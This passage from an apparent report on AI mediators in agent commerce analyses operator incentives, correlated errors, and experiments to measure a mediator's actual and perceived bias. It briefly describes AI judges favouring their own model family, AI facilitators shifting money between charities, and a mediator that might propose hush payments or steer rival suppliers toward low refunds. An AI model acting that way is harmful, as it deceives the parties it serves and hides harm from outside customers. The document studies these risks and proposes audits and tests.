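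An AI mediator that tries to put the parties first can still fail them, because a party's interests can be hard to judge from outside. One divorce mediator described clients who had suffered domestic violence and knowingly gave up legal claims to end the marriage quickly. An AI that held out for better financial terms, or stopped the mediation for safety reasons, would have gone against their wishes. The stakes in a $1,000 dispute are much lower, but a buyer may also prefer $400 today to $550 after two weeks of argument.

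Another mediator said that when lawyers obstructed a settlement, he turned to the executives they represented and looked for the most reasonable one. An AI mediator could similarly contact an agent's principal when the agent seems to be the obstacle, provided both sides had agreed to this in advance.

The operator's interests may be harder to deal with. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that a mediating agent priced per agreement may favour quick agreements, and therefore the party that can decide fastest. Suppose one mediator settles 90 of 100 disputes, but in 20 of those a principal gets less than it could have expected from arbitration. Another settles 75, and every principal in those settlements does better than it could have expected from arbitration. If the operator charges $10 per settlement, it earns $900 from the first mediator and $750 from the second, although the second produced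 75 good settlements and the first only 70.

A flat fee for each dispute would remove this incentive, and comparing the terms with each principal's reservation value would expose the bad deals. But a marketplace might still favour a supplier with 500 disputes a year over a buyer with one. Lawyers disagree about whether a legal duty of loyalty would help. Yang and Nyarko cite critics who argue that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and a reply that the law already governs people who owe duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for their own mediator, which served two individuals in one sale and made no money from their information, but those conditions would not hold for a marketplace that mediates between its own customers.

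Some settlements benefit both principals at the expense of outsiders. In the refund experiment, one natural trade was a refund in exchange for removing a bad review, which deprives future customers of a warning. Suppose instead that the supplier's software has damaged ten customers' files. The supplier could pay the first buyer an extra $100 to keep quiet, which would save it $4,850 if it then avoided nine more refunds of $550. A mediator looking for joint gains might suggest this without intending to harm the other nine customers. A mediator that serves rival suppliers could also learn what each would pay and steer them all towards the same low refund.

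Mao and colleagues include market manipulation among five kinds of threat to agent commerce, but they do not estimate how often mediators would take part in it. An operator could ban terms that restrict reviews or complaints and let an outside auditor read the logs. The auditor would need to see many cases, because a low refund looks harmless until the auditor finds it in 1,000 disputes.

### One error in thousands of disputes

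Human mediators make different mistakes, so many of them cancel out. Suppose 10,000 disputes go to separate mediators, each of whom misses the fair figure by $50 in a random direction. The errors would typically add up to a net transfer of about $5,000 between buyers and suppliers. If one AI mediator handled every case and always erred by $50 in the buyers' favour, the transfer would be $500,000.

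Asking the same model again is a poor way to check its verdict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large tests in which AI judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts at a rate above 0.95 but were systematically biased. Parties may also learn to exploit a predictable error. If the mediator always blamed the buyer for an unspecified date format, suppliers would have a reason to leave the format out of their contracts.

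Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time. Models trained on similar data may share many of their mistakes, so an operator should also send a random sample of disputes to human experts.

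### Testing actual and perceived bias

Disputants cannot reliably tell whether an AI mediator is biased. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, lists neutrality among the benefits that people expect from AI mediation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that people may see AI as less biased than humans. This trust can be misplaced, as it was with the AI facilitators that shifted money between charities. A fair mediator can also look biased, for example when it helps one party explain its case. Actual and perceived bias need separate tests because actual bias affects the terms of a settlement, while perceived bias affects whether the principals approve them.

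Researchers can test a mediator for actual bias by writing down the facts of a dispute and having models A and B write the two sides' submissions, then swap sides and write them again. Suppose a mediator built on model A proposes an average of $570 when A writes for the buyer and $530 when A writes for the supplier. Because the facts are the same, the $40 difference has to come from which model wrote for which side.

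The difference could mean that the mediator favours its own model, or that A writes more persuasively. Both are faults, but they need different remedies. Researchers can separate them by giving the same submissions to a mediator built on model C, which wrote neither. If its proposals differ by only $10, persuasive writing probably accounts for about $10 of the original difference and favouritism for the other $30.

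Awuni and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, to measure how much each judge favoured its own model family. A simpler comparison of each judge's support for its own family and for others had made Qwen look very biased and Yi hardly biased, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. With the answers fixed, both favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

The test should also swap the order of the submissions, the parties' names and any labels that identify their models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that model labels can bias a judge. Some of the names should come from different countries because language models may take an overly Western perspective, as *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* warns. If proposals have a standard deviation of $100 across disputes, about 175 disputes in each version would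 give an 80% chance of detecting a $30 difference. Using the same disputes in every version should reduce that number.

To test for perceived bias, researchers would show all the principals the same transcript and the same $550 proposal, and vary only what they believe about the mediator. Each principal would be told at random that the mediator runs on their own agent's model, the opponent's or neither. The researchers would ask each one whether the process was fair and whether they would approve the terms. If 80% approve when told the mediator shares neither side's model and 60% when told it shares the opponent's, the operator has good reason to use a model that neither side uses, even if the first test found no bias.
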